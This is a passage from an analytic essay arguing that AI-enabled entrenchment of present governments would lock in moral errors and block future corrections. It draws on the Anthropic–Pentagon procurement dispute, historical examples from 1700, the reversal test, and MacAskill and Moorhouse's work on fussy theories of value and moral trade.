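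On 15 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that the department had decided first and found its reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The challenge was still open in mid-November, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned contractors that they remained at legal risk if they relied on Claude.

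So far, the government has been able to punish Anthropic but not to make it accept the new terms. It didn't need Anthropic to accept them, because it had other suppliers. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. One company's refusal won't stop a government from entrenching itself if a competitor will help.

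The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the result. The court accepted the risk that AI might refuse instructions as a good reason to exclude it. The department's concern was serious, since people could die if its software did so during a battle. But soldiers and officials can limit a ruler's power by refusing orders they think are wrong, and a government that wanted to put down protests could use the same argument to choose AI that never refused.

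Anthropic's terms were a weak protection. The company had already loosened them for national security work and could do so again. Voters also can't remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as they can a president. A law against mass surveillance would bind every supplier and the government, if the courts could enforce it.

Leicht expects the US government to take control of the most advanced AI gradually. Companies already ask officials before releasing new models, and he says the government told OpenAI to delay one series. A recent executive order lets the government see new models before anyone else, which will make it easier to hold them back. A president who wanted to go further could use existing laws on exports and defence production to turn a private AI company into something close to a government body. His forecast is plausible, but Leicht admits that officials often partly reverse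 such measures. The June export controls, for example, lasted less than three weeks.

### Would those in power want it to last?

Many leaders leave office when they lose an election or reach a term limit, so a government with the means to stay in power won't necessarily use them. But leaders could take steps whose effects last a thousand years without planning that far ahead.

Fear of rivals may be the strongest motive for entrenchment. A government that expects another state to become a hegemon has good reason to try to become one first. Forethought's note warns that countries left out of a leading AGI project might steal its models, neglect safety or attack it. Any of these would give the leader more reason to secure its position. Leicht sees a similar pattern within the United States, where officials who would prefer not to deal with AI respond to one threat after another by adding controls.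 Each control may be sensible, but together they could entrench the government even if it never intended that.

Rulers may also fear for their own safety. Libyan rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, two months after taking his capital, and any dictator with many enemies has reason to want the kind of AI workforce Davidson and colleagues describe, which would be loyal only to him. This fear affects which safeguards a government will accept. Forethought's newsletter notes that military commanders have good reason to want codes that prove an order is genuine, since these protect their control. Commanders often resist rules that require a second person to approve their orders.

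Ideology can motivate democrats as well as dictators, since people who believe their values are right usually want them to survive. The people who wrote West Germany's 1949 constitution had lived through Nazi rule, and they forbade any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. In older autocracies, ideology may matter less. If Caplan is right that careerists eventually replace believers, China's officials may care more about keeping their posts than about communism, but wanting to keep their posts also gives them a reason to keep the party in power.

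Longer lives would strengthen all these motives. A ruler aged 72 has little personal stake in who governs in 2100, unless he expects to be alive then. In September 2025, an open microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Xi had already abolished China's two-term limit for presidents in 2018, and Putin had changed Russia's constitution in 2020 so that he could run again.

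P2 requires only that some governments try. If each of the world's 92 autocracies independently had just a 5% chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try would be over 99%. Rulers copy one another and face some of the same pressures, so the true figure could be lower, but it would be surprising if none tried.

Having the means is a harder condition to meet. China is the clearest candidate because it has advanced AI of its own, a ruling party that faces no real elections, and a leader with no term limit. The United States has better AI and more chips, but a president who wanted to stay in power permanently would still have to overcome the courts and the voters. Most other autocracies would depend on one of these two countries for their AI, and could stay entrenched only as long as that country kept supplying them.

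## Judging a political order from inside and from outside

The people who decide whether to entrench a government will mostly have grown up under it, and many will sincerely think it deserves to last. If P3 is true, they are wrong, because present governments and the values they embody fall far short of the best available. Testing P3 therefore requires judging how strongly people's approval of their own government counts as evidence that it deserves to last.

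People judge a political order from inside when it has shaped their standards, information and interests. They judge it from outside when they see it from another time, society or position, or when it excludes them. Many people do some of both. A Norwegian woman in 1900 saw the system partly from outside, because she obeyed the law but couldn't vote in national elections, and partly from inside, because her schoolteachers had taught her what to think of it.

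Forecasters use the terms "inside view" and "outside view" differently, to distinguish between methods of judging rather than between judges. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view if they add up the time for each job, and the outside view if they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. A loyal citizen could take a forecaster's outside view of her own country by asking how often governments that thought well of themselves have turned out to be unjust.

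### How governments influence the verdict

Children learn what a good government is before they can compare governments. Many French children around 1700 learned that a good king defended the Catholic faith. By that standard, Louis XIV had done well in 1685 when he outlawed Protestant worship. A French Catholic could know exactly what had happened to the Protestants and still approve.

Governments can also keep facts from people whose standards might lead them to object. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery, while Southern postmasters refused to deliver abolitionist pamphlets. A white voter in South Carolina might believe in human dignity but rarely read anything by people who had escaped from slavery.

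A government can also influence how people judge it by rewarding those who support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* quotes the English clergyman Thomas Sherlock, who wrote in 1704 that maintaining the established form of government was the "First and Highest Duty" of people in society. Sherlock later became Bishop of London. The Crown's ministers chose the bishops and would hardly have chosen a man who preached rebellion. People who looked to their bishops for guidance would therefore hear that the government deserved obedience, even if every bishop was sincere.

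Teachers, journalists and the people who decide promotions sometimes disagree, which limits how far a government can control the standards people learn, the information they get and the rewards they receive. If one AI system taught children, answered adults' questions and decided which officials to promote, whoever controlled it could influence all three together.

Danish schools rightly teach children that torture is wrong. This kind of influence makes citizens' approval of their government weaker evidence that the government is good, but it doesn't make their approval evidence that the government is bad.

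### When contentment is evidence

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after this story. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for what happens when people stop wanting things they can't have, without deciding to stop.

The economist Amartya Sen took an example from a 1944 survey, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers questioned near Calcutta said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty of the widows did, though widows were generally among the most deprived people in the region. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect so little that they no longer complained.

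The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Badly nourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, had no clean water but didn't seem to regard this as an injustice. After a government programme told them what they could ask for, they began demanding better services from local officials.

Dismissing everyone who is content with little would be patronising. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) distinguishes sour grapes from healthy adaptation. A person who goes deaf and comes to love sign language may have discovered something good. One useful test is whether people stay content once they know about the alternatives and could have them. Danes can read foreign newspapers and move to Germany, so their contentment with Denmark counts for more than North Koreans' professed contentment with North Korea.

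People tend to prefer what they already have, even when they have no disappointment to console themselves for. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias when the preference is irrational. They describe a study that asked two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable power than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable power, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper one. In the group with unreliable power, 58.3% chose to keep theirs and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

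Some customers may have had good reasons, such as a business that needed steady power. But if people judge constitutions the way these customers judged electricity, citizens of very different countries will each think their own system is about right, and we will learn little from their opinions about which system is better.

### If the governments of 1700 had lasted

Suppose that in 1700 the world's governments had obtained loyal AI systems to do the work of their soldiers and officials, sincerely judged their own laws good, and made those laws permanent. The table shows some of the laws that would still be in force.

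| Government in 1700 | What it would have made permanent | When it ended in law |
|---|---|---|
| England | Slavery in its American and Caribbean colonies | 1834 in most of the British Empire, 1865 in the United States |
| France | The ban on Protestant worship | 1791 |
| Russia | Serfdom | 1861 |
| Japan | The ban on Christianity | 1873 |
| China | Execution by slicing | 1905 |
| Spain | The Inquisition | 1834 |

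These governments disagreed about much, including which religion was true, and AI could have preserved all their disagreements. But none of them gave women an equal say in government, so if AI had entrenched them all, women would still not have an equal say in any country. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) notes that such wrongs often weren't obvious even to their victims. They came from prevailing moral beliefs, not a shortage of resources, so greater wealth alone wouldn't necessarily have ended them.

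The example of entrenchment in 1700 shows that a government can sincerely approve of its own laws and still be a terrible choice to make permanent. It doesn't show that political change is always for the better, since entrenchment would also have prevented Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, both of which replaced earlier governments.

A defender of present governments has to explain why their approval of themselves should count for more than that of past governments. Having corrected the great errors of the past is not enough, because earlier societies could also look back on real progress. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) points out that the Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams also thinks that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who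 got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when many Americans took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is probably not the first.

A better answer is that some countries now have science, a free press, elections and declarations of human rights, none of which was common in 1700. We can test this answer against 1950, two years after the United Nations adopted its Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Britain was sending men to prison for homosexual acts, the southern US states ran segregated schools, Swiss women couldn't vote in national elections, and France ruled Algeria. Free speech and elections later helped people change the first three, though Algeria's independence took a war. This is a good reason to trust open societies to find some of their mistakes eventually, but it gives us little reason to think they have already found them all, and entrenchment might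 take away the means of finding the rest.

### Wrongs nobody has noticed

Williams argues that his own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He means serious, large-scale wrongdoing that is partly the fault of many members of society. The harm has to be closer to death or slavery than to insult, and he has in mind a scale comparable to a million victims a year.

One of his reasons is the record of past societies, and another is that there are so many ways to go wrong. He asks readers to imagine that all their favourite political causes have triumphed and consider what might still be badly wrong. Americans kill about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, that is morally comparable to a million human deaths. The United States may imprison far too many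 people, or may fail victims by punishing crimes too lightly. If abortion is equivalent to murder, the law permits an enormous wrong, but if it isn't, social pressure may push many women into raising children they would otherwise not have had.

Suppose someone is 95% sure, on each of 15 independent issues, that society isn't making a catastrophic mistake. The chance that it is making none of the 15 mistakes is then 0.95^15, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not making at least one.

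Williams calls these figures conservative, since a full list would have more than 15 issues and some would carry more than a 5% risk. But the result also depends on whether the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one would be 75% if no two could occur together, and only 5% if they always occurred together. A society that reasons well about prisons probably reasons better than average about foreign aid too, so the mistakes may be correlated, and the chance of having avoided them all could be higher than 46%. Williams's "probably" is therefore less secure than the arithmetic suggests. Even so, a one in four chance of at least one mistake would be alarming for an order that might last a million years.

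This argument applies to well-governed countries as well as dictatorships. Denmark has honest elections and little corruption. It also has about twice as many farmed pigs as people. If the suffering of pigs matters nearly as much as some philosophers think, honest elections and low corruption have not prevented an enormous wrong there.

MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion by asking how the present looks to people with different moral views. Many religious believers think most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million killings a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Socialists see exploitation and extreme inequality, while environmentalists see people destroying species and the climate. These views can't all be right, but hardly any widely held moral view implies that the world is close to the best it could be.

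Williams is concerned with wrongdoing, whereas MacAskill is concerned with lost value, whether or not anyone is to blame. P3 is also about value, so MacAskill's version supports it more directly. Neither version shows that the system of government is to blame. If Danes mistreat pigs because most voters want cheap pork, the main fault lies in the voters' values, and the same elections could end the practice once voters changed their minds. So a government could act on seriously mistaken values and still have quite good procedures for correcting them.

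Politicians with good intentions can destroy such procedures. In 1861, the US Congress tried to prevent a civil war by passing the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the Corwin Amendment, because they might have been wrong.

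### Turning the question round

Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to check whether someone has good reasons for preferring present arrangements. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to increase something that could take many values, such as average human intelligence. We can then ask whether reducing it would be good. If both changes seem bad, the person has to explain why the present level is better than those slightly above or below it. Only a few levels can have that property, so without an explanation we should suspect status quo bias.

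We can apply this to prison sentences, the number of immigrants a country admits, or the length of a president's term. Someone who thinks prison sentences should be neither longer nor shorter may be right, but needs a reason. Bostrom and Ord discuss several kinds of reason, and each has a political version.

One argument for keeping a political order as it is holds that a long process of selection has already found the best arrangement. Evolution has probably given people hearts of about the right size, and centuries of trial and error may have done the same for a constitution. But evolution selects for reproduction, not happiness. Political selection likewise favors regimes that are good at surviving, which helps their subjects only so far as survival requires governing well. Conditions also change. Bostrom and Ord point out that a taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce but harms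 them now that it is plentiful. Rules that suited a country of farmers may similarly work badly in a country full of AI.

The disruption of switching is often a better reason to keep an existing system. The metric system is better than the American one, but for the United States the disruption of switching might outweigh the benefits. To deal with this objection, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. In their example, a poison in the water supply damages people's brains, and doctors use a safe treatment to restore their intelligence to its old level. Years later the poison disappears, so people are about to become cleverer than they ever were. Hardly anyone would put the poison back to prevent this, which suggests the treatment would have been worth having even without the poison.

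A government could face a similar choice. Suppose a fire destroys many public records, and parliament passes a strict openness law so that citizens can find out as much as they could before. Archivists later recover the records, so citizens can now find out more than ever. If nobody can give a good reason to repeal the law, the government was probably too secretive before the fire.

The test also applies to critics of entrenchment. They think it would be bad to make governments harder to remove, so they should say whether it would be good to make them easier to remove than they are now. Most would say yes for China, but many would say no for Denmark, and they would have to explain why Danish governments are already exactly as removable as they should be. Their best explanation is that making governments too easy to remove is less risky, because voters could usually tighten the rules again,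 whereas nobody could undo the mistake if AI made a government impossible to remove. This justifies caution about entrenchment, but it doesn't show that Danish governments are now as easy to remove as they should be.

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think. The test may not be useful in politics, because replacing a monarchy with a republic changes many things at once. Bostrom and Ord say that the test gives less definite answers about large changes. They also suggest that people may have less status quo bias about economic policy than about human nature, because they have more practice thinking about it.

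### Judging without a neutral standpoint

Outsiders also have their own standards, interests and gaps in their knowledge. In 1817, the British philosopher James Mill published a long history of India without having visited the country or learned any of its languages. He claimed that this made him more impartial. Using standards he had learned from his own society, he judged Indian civilisation to be backward. The East India Company then rewarded him for his conclusions with a job helping to govern India.

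Outsiders' judgments are shaped by their own societies, just as insiders' are, so an outsider's opinion isn't automatically better. Outsiders are useful because they are likely to make different errors from insiders. If people from several very different societies all condemn a practice that its own society accepts, it is harder to attribute their verdict to any one upbringing.

A deeper objection is that we call the past worse because we judge it by our own standards. Many people in 1700 would have been appalled by the present. MacAskill lists their likely complaints, including sexual freedom, a lack of respect for elders, and the loss of honour and warrior virtues. Even if moral views drifted with no tendency to improve, each generation would still tend to find its great-grandparents' values stranger than its parents', and would see history as a steady approach to its own opinions. The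 appearance of moral progress is therefore weak evidence that moral views have improved.

Someone who accepts this could conclude that entrenchment is a good idea. If values only drift, future people will probably hold values we would dislike, and fixing ours now would prevent that. This position is consistent, and Williams doesn't answer it, because he assumes that there are moral truths for a society to get wrong.

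But people can doubt their present values without believing in objective moral truths. MacAskill suggests that they can ask what they would prefer after an ideal process of reflection. Most people want to be fair or kind and know they could be mistaken about what that requires, so they don't want to enforce their current opinions regardless of what they might later learn. Louis XIV could also have argued for fixing his values to prevent drift, and few people now wish he had succeeded.

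Some people condemned the order of 1700 by standards of their own time. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned their fellow Quakers to oppose slavery. They appealed to the Golden Rule, which nearly every Christian slaveholder professed. The Quakers passed the petition from one meeting to another and took no action. Slavery was wrong by a standard that the society already had, but most of its members hadn't applied that standard to slavery.

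### What insiders know

Insiders can understand things that outsiders miss. In the 1970s, Indonesian officials urged rice farmers in Bali to plant as often as they could, instead of following the calendar of the island's water temples. The officials saw the calendar as only a religious practice. Pests multiplied and water ran short. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing later showed that the calendar had controlled pests by having neighbouring farmers leave their fields fallow at the same time.

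Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who became conservatism's most influential thinker, believed that much of a society's knowledge is "latent wisdom", contained in customs that nobody can fully explain. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott similarly criticized people who try to run a country from a theory. On this view, an institution may have a reason that an outsider has failed to find.

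This is a strong argument against replacing a whole constitution just because it looks irrational. It does less to show that an old institution is good, since slavery was old too. James Mill complained that Burke wanted to protect things merely because they existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this objection works only against conservatives who would preserve whatever system they found, including fascism. Other conservatives value traditions that people keep testing and improving. They have no reason to defend an autocracy that allows no gradual change.

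Burke's argument therefore counts against lock-in. He thought that a state must be able to change in order to preserve itself. Customs improve because people adjust them when they work badly, and an AI system that enforced today's rules forever would stop that process. Conservative rules wouldn't have reassured Oakeshott, who thought that even a plan to resist all planning belonged to the style of politics he opposed.

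The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a different reason to keep what exists. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed it and used the same rare material to make an even better statue of Eve. Many people would want him to keep *David*, because it is a particular valuable thing and not just a certain amount of beauty.

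Someone could feel the same way about a parliament that has met for centuries, and so have a reason to keep it even if P3 is true and a better assembly is possible. Nebel argues that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational when it rests on existing value of this kind. But this reason applies only to things that are already valuable, so it doesn't support keeping a secret police force. Pugh and colleagues find that the bias is strongest for things with a long shared history, which would favour an old parliament over a new dictatorship.

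They add that it can be outweighed, and Cohen declined to say how easily. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a passage in which Cohen compares values to the ingredients of a cake and says he cares less about their proportions. Harry objects that philosophers should care about proportions. They matter a great deal for entrenchment, because attachment to an old parliament might outweigh ten years of slightly better government, but it is much harder to believe that it outweighs ten thousand.

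### Governments that listen to outsiders

A government's good opinion of itself is more credible when it gives outsiders a way to be heard. In 1789, Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom from slavery, published his life story in London. He and other campaigners against the slave trade could print books, hold meetings and send petitions to Parliament. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, though most enslaved people in the British Empire were not freed until the 1830s. The same campaign would have been very difficult in Russia at the time.

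This reply deserves a lot of weight. A society that has invited its harshest critics to speak, and has changed its laws when they were right, has better grounds for confidence than one that has jailed them. However, about three in four people live under autocracies, where critics have much less chance of being heard. Even the most open democracy gives some outsiders too little say. Foreigners can't vote in its elections, and animals and people who aren't yet born can't speak for themselves. Entrenchment could also make politicians less willing to listen if they had nothing to fear from ignoring complaints.

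After these replies, P3 is more plausible as a reason for doubt than as a confident judgement. Present governments have probably built some serious wrong into law or custom, and their citizens' approval is weak evidence against that. But we can't tell from the argument which wrong it is. The moral views MacAskill lists all imply that something is badly wrong, and their remedies are incompatible. Williams's argument also applies to any imagined ideal society, so a revolutionary with a plan for one would be just as likely to have a blind spot. How much such a flaw would reduce the value of the long-run future is a separate question.

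### People designed to approve

With enough technology, a ruler could remove the outside view by designing citizens to support him, as MacAskill imagines in Forethought's essay on path-dependence. Designers might eventually choose the preferences of biological children as well as those of digital people. A dictator whose subjects were certain never to rebel would not need to watch them. Visitors would find no secret police or political prisoners, and everyone they met would praise the government.

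If people were designed to approve of their government whether it is good or bad, their approval would give a visitor no evidence that it is good. Suppose the visitor thinks the government is equally likely to be good or bad. Ordinary people have a 90% chance of approving of it if it is good and a 30% chance if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, their approval raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the people were designed to approve in either case, the chance stays at 50%.

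Education can have a weaker version of the same effect. If schools raised the chance that people approve of a bad government from 30% to 80%, their approval would raise the visitor's estimate only to about 53%. But schools don't succeed with everyone. Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in Charleston and became leading abolitionists. Designers who could reliably choose people's values could ensure that nobody like the Grimkés existed.

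This could happen without a dictator. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, as it may, it depends on new people who don't simply inherit their parents' opinions. Loving parents could end moral progress by accident if they gave their children all their own values. Adults might also modify themselves. A party member could prove his loyalty by making his support for the party irrevocable, and others might feel pressure to do the same.

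Designed citizens could still be happy, and their happiness might be worth a great deal. Their lives might be excellent if a good life consists of getting what one wants, but if it also requires knowledge and independence, they might lack something important without missing it. MacAskill notes that owning a being with moral status might be wrong even if it enjoyed its work. We can't use the citizens' approval to decide which of these views is right, because they would approve in any case.

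A ruler who wanted to know whether his government was good would have to create people without built-in approval of it, give them accurate information and let them answer freely. He would see no reason to do this if he had given himself the same unshakeable loyalty as his subjects.

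## Whether entrenchment would foreclose better futures

According to P4, entrenched power would stop the corrections that could close the gap between present governments and the best available ones. This would matter less if almost any peaceful, prosperous future were close to the best, since the world would then not need most corrections. It would also matter less if rulers reliably found and fixed their own mistakes.

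### Why a pleasant future can fall short

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a future that most people would be glad to live in. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and able to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this common-sense utopia and argue that it might still miss most of the value that people could have achieved.

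They measure a future's value by comparing it to gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.4 if it is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. They call a future near-best if its value is above 0.9 and mostly great if its value is above 0.5. The 0.5 threshold is the relevant one for the central argument, which is only about achieving most of the achievable value.

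Their claim is strong on this measure, because if common-sense utopia scores below 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, and add that taking such a gamble on other people's behalf might be wrong even if it were better.

People living in a utopia might not notice what was wrong with it. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's wellbeing consists only of good experiences, of getting what one wants, or also of things like knowledge and friendship. This disagreement hardly matters when someone opens a clinic, because better health helps on every account, but it would matter enormously to a civilisation that could design minds. Such a civilisation might fill the galaxy with blissful beings who know nothing and have no friends, which would be superb if experience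 is all that counts and a terrible waste if it isn't. A free and happy society might also ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural, or let whoever reached distant stars first keep them for ever.

One flaw can do this much damage if the value of a future is more like a product than a sum. If we score a future from 0 to 1 on ten things, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, and multiply the scores, a future that gets 0.9 on all ten has a value of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Averaging the scores would give 0.9. In an example from MacAskill's series of essays, six scores average 0.78 but multiply to 0.02, because one of them is 0.03.

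Moorhouse and MacAskill also work through a version with five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. So even if we take the 99.9th percentile, rather than 1, as the best that was realistically possible, the future at the 75th percentile achieves only about 7% of it.

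This model explains how a pleasant future could fall short, but it doesn't establish that one would. The result depends on multiplying the scores and on how finely we divide the list. If a future scores 0.9 on freedom, and we replace that with scores of 0.9 for freedom of speech and 0.9 for freedom of movement, its value drops although nothing in it has changed. Multiplication seems most natural within a single life. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who has everything except relief from severe depression, and whose life may be no better than average. Multiplication is less natural across lives, because one town's friendships don't become worthless when another town lacks them.

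### Which theories of value agree

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value fussy if it counts very few likely futures as mostly great, and easygoing if it counts many. They find that most theories are fussy, though for different reasons.

| Theory of value | What a mostly great future needs | Fussy? |
|---|---|---|
| Value keeps rising in proportion to the resources people use well | Nearly all reachable resources, put to almost exactly the best use | Yes |
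| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Much the same, since humanity can change so large a total only slightly | Yes |
| Humanity's own contribution has a low upper limit, and goods and bads count separately | Almost no suffering or other bads anywhere | Yes |
| Humanity's own contribution has a low upper limit, and bads are subtracted from goods first | More good than bad | No |

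On the theory in the first row, which includes the standard form of utilitarianism, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

The theory in the third row doesn't require such scale, but it is very sensitive to suffering. The reachable universe has roughly 10^22 stars. If a civilisation spread across all of them and devoted one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad things, it would create one star system's worth of misery. If one star system of happiness gets more than halfway to the upper limit, and the limits are symmetrical, then one star system of misery gets more than halfway to the lower limit, and the total can't reach 0.5.

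Only the theory in the last row is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has odd results. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled a million galaxies of joy, the future would be worth nothing. Under this theory, adding a single happy solar system would make it mostly great.

Many people's ordinary judgements are nevertheless easygoing. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) grants that, by common-sense intuitions, we should not give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good that future is. The table also leaves out theories on which some futures can't be compared. A reader who thinks that free and happy people living in peace is about as good as things get has a respectable reason to reject the idea of a narrow target.

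But P4 doesn't depend on the target being as narrow as the fussy theories imply. Common-sense utopia includes freedom for everyone and hardly any animal suffering. A world that kept its present mix of governments, with three in four people under autocracy and billions of animals in factory farms, would have neither. So even on an easygoing view the world needs some large corrections, and on the fussy theories it needs many more, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

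### Would the powerful aim at the good?

People often hit narrow targets by aiming at them. Very few ways of arranging metal produce something that can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers whether people with power might steer towards the best future in the same way. For this to happen, most of them would have to work out what is good and care enough to bring it about.

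In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many of the people he has talked to think even a single ruler of the whole world would have quite a good chance of producing a near-best future. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives some reasons for this hope: human brains are very similar, moral views have already converged a good deal, and negotiation can produce compromises between the views that remain. If all this is right, it hardly matters who is in charge, and P4 is false.

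Moorhouse and MacAskill think present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about what they are for. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The US government pressed the Mormon Church for years to give up polygamy, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after 10 metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

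Great wealth might make rulers more generous. Once a ruler has every comfort he wants, he might spend the rest on doing good even if he only weakly wants to. Billionaires are a rough test of this. Together they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. We can't infer from this what someone a million times richer would do, but some selfish wants, such as for more galaxies or more copies of oneself, have no natural limit.

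Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, the truth may be very strange, and people who discover it may not want to act on it. If there are no such facts, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Two people could both decide that only pleasure matters but disagree about which of the vast range of possible experiences is best, and each might then think the other's ideal future wastes nearly all the value it could have had.

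The argument leaves room for a middle position, in which humans share enough to reach similar views even though aliens would not. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that shared human nature is too imprecise to pick out one kind of experience from so many. Their reply is convincing if value is fussy, but if value is easygoing, rough agreement would be enough, and it is more reasonable to hope that rulers will converge on something good.

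### Trade between moral views

People who disagree can still help each other through what philosophers call moral trade. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in return for Annie's promise not to drop litter, and both will think the world has improved.

This kind of compromise could work on a much larger scale. Suppose most people want a comfortable civilisation in the Milky Way and care little about anything further away, while a small minority wants as many flourishing beings as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, and if the minority were right about what is valuable, the future would be close to the best possible even though most people never agreed with them.

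Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the likeliest route to a mostly great future, but they see several ways it could fail. If many groups want as much of the universe as they can get, for incompatible purposes, they have little to trade. One group could extort resources from another by threatening to create something the other hates, such as vast numbers of suffering animals. A majority could ban the goods that a minority values most. And if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the best moral view.

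In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. Considering the possibility of convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. The estimate is an average, so it could describe a 7% chance of an almost perfect future and a 93% chance of an almost worthless one, or a certainty of something in between. It is a personal judgement that nobody can test. But much of the estimate depends on the possibility of trade, so by MacAskill's reasoning, a form of government that left nobody to trade with would lower it.

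If MacAskill is even roughly right, the stakes are large. He considers a world with an 80% chance of survival and, if it survives, a future worth 10% of the best possible one. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction, because 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 both equal 0.1.

A wider spread of power could also change how people choose to use their resources. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person would most like to fill it with copies of himself. He values a galaxy of flourishing strangers a thousandth as much, and doesn't care about other people's copies. Acting alone, each person makes copies of himself, but if they all agree to create flourishing strangers instead, each gets a million galaxies that he values a thousandth as much as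 one of his own copies, which is a thousand times better by his own values. A sole ruler has nobody to make this agreement with, so he lacks this reason to create flourishing strangers instead of copies.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also give a version with $100 trillion to spend. A sole ruler spends $400 on his own comforts, nothing on the good that everyone values, and the rest on copies of himself. When ten billion people share the money and coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on the shared good. If they can't coordinate, they spend nothing on it, because each would rather let the others pay. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think the solution most likely to work is a government that taxes people to fund the causes voters choose. So a lasting democracy might do very well by this standard, while billionaires acting independently would do no better than a dictator.

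The result depends on people's preferences. If everyone always gave the same fixed share of income to good causes, however much their money could achieve, coordination would change nothing.

### What entrenchment would take away

Corrections have come from several sources, and entrenching a ruler threatens most of them.

Competition between governments lets people compare them. According to Caplan, such comparisons led Soviet officials to lose faith in communism. A hegemon could leave people with no other government to compare it to. If every government were entrenched, people could still compare them but couldn't act on what they learned.

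Public opinion changes partly because new generations replace old ones. In 1958, 4% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and in 2021, 94% did. Some people changed their minds, but many of those who had disapproved in 1958 were dead by 2021. Rulers who lived for centuries, or AI systems that upheld the values of dead rulers, would preserve opinions that would otherwise have faded.

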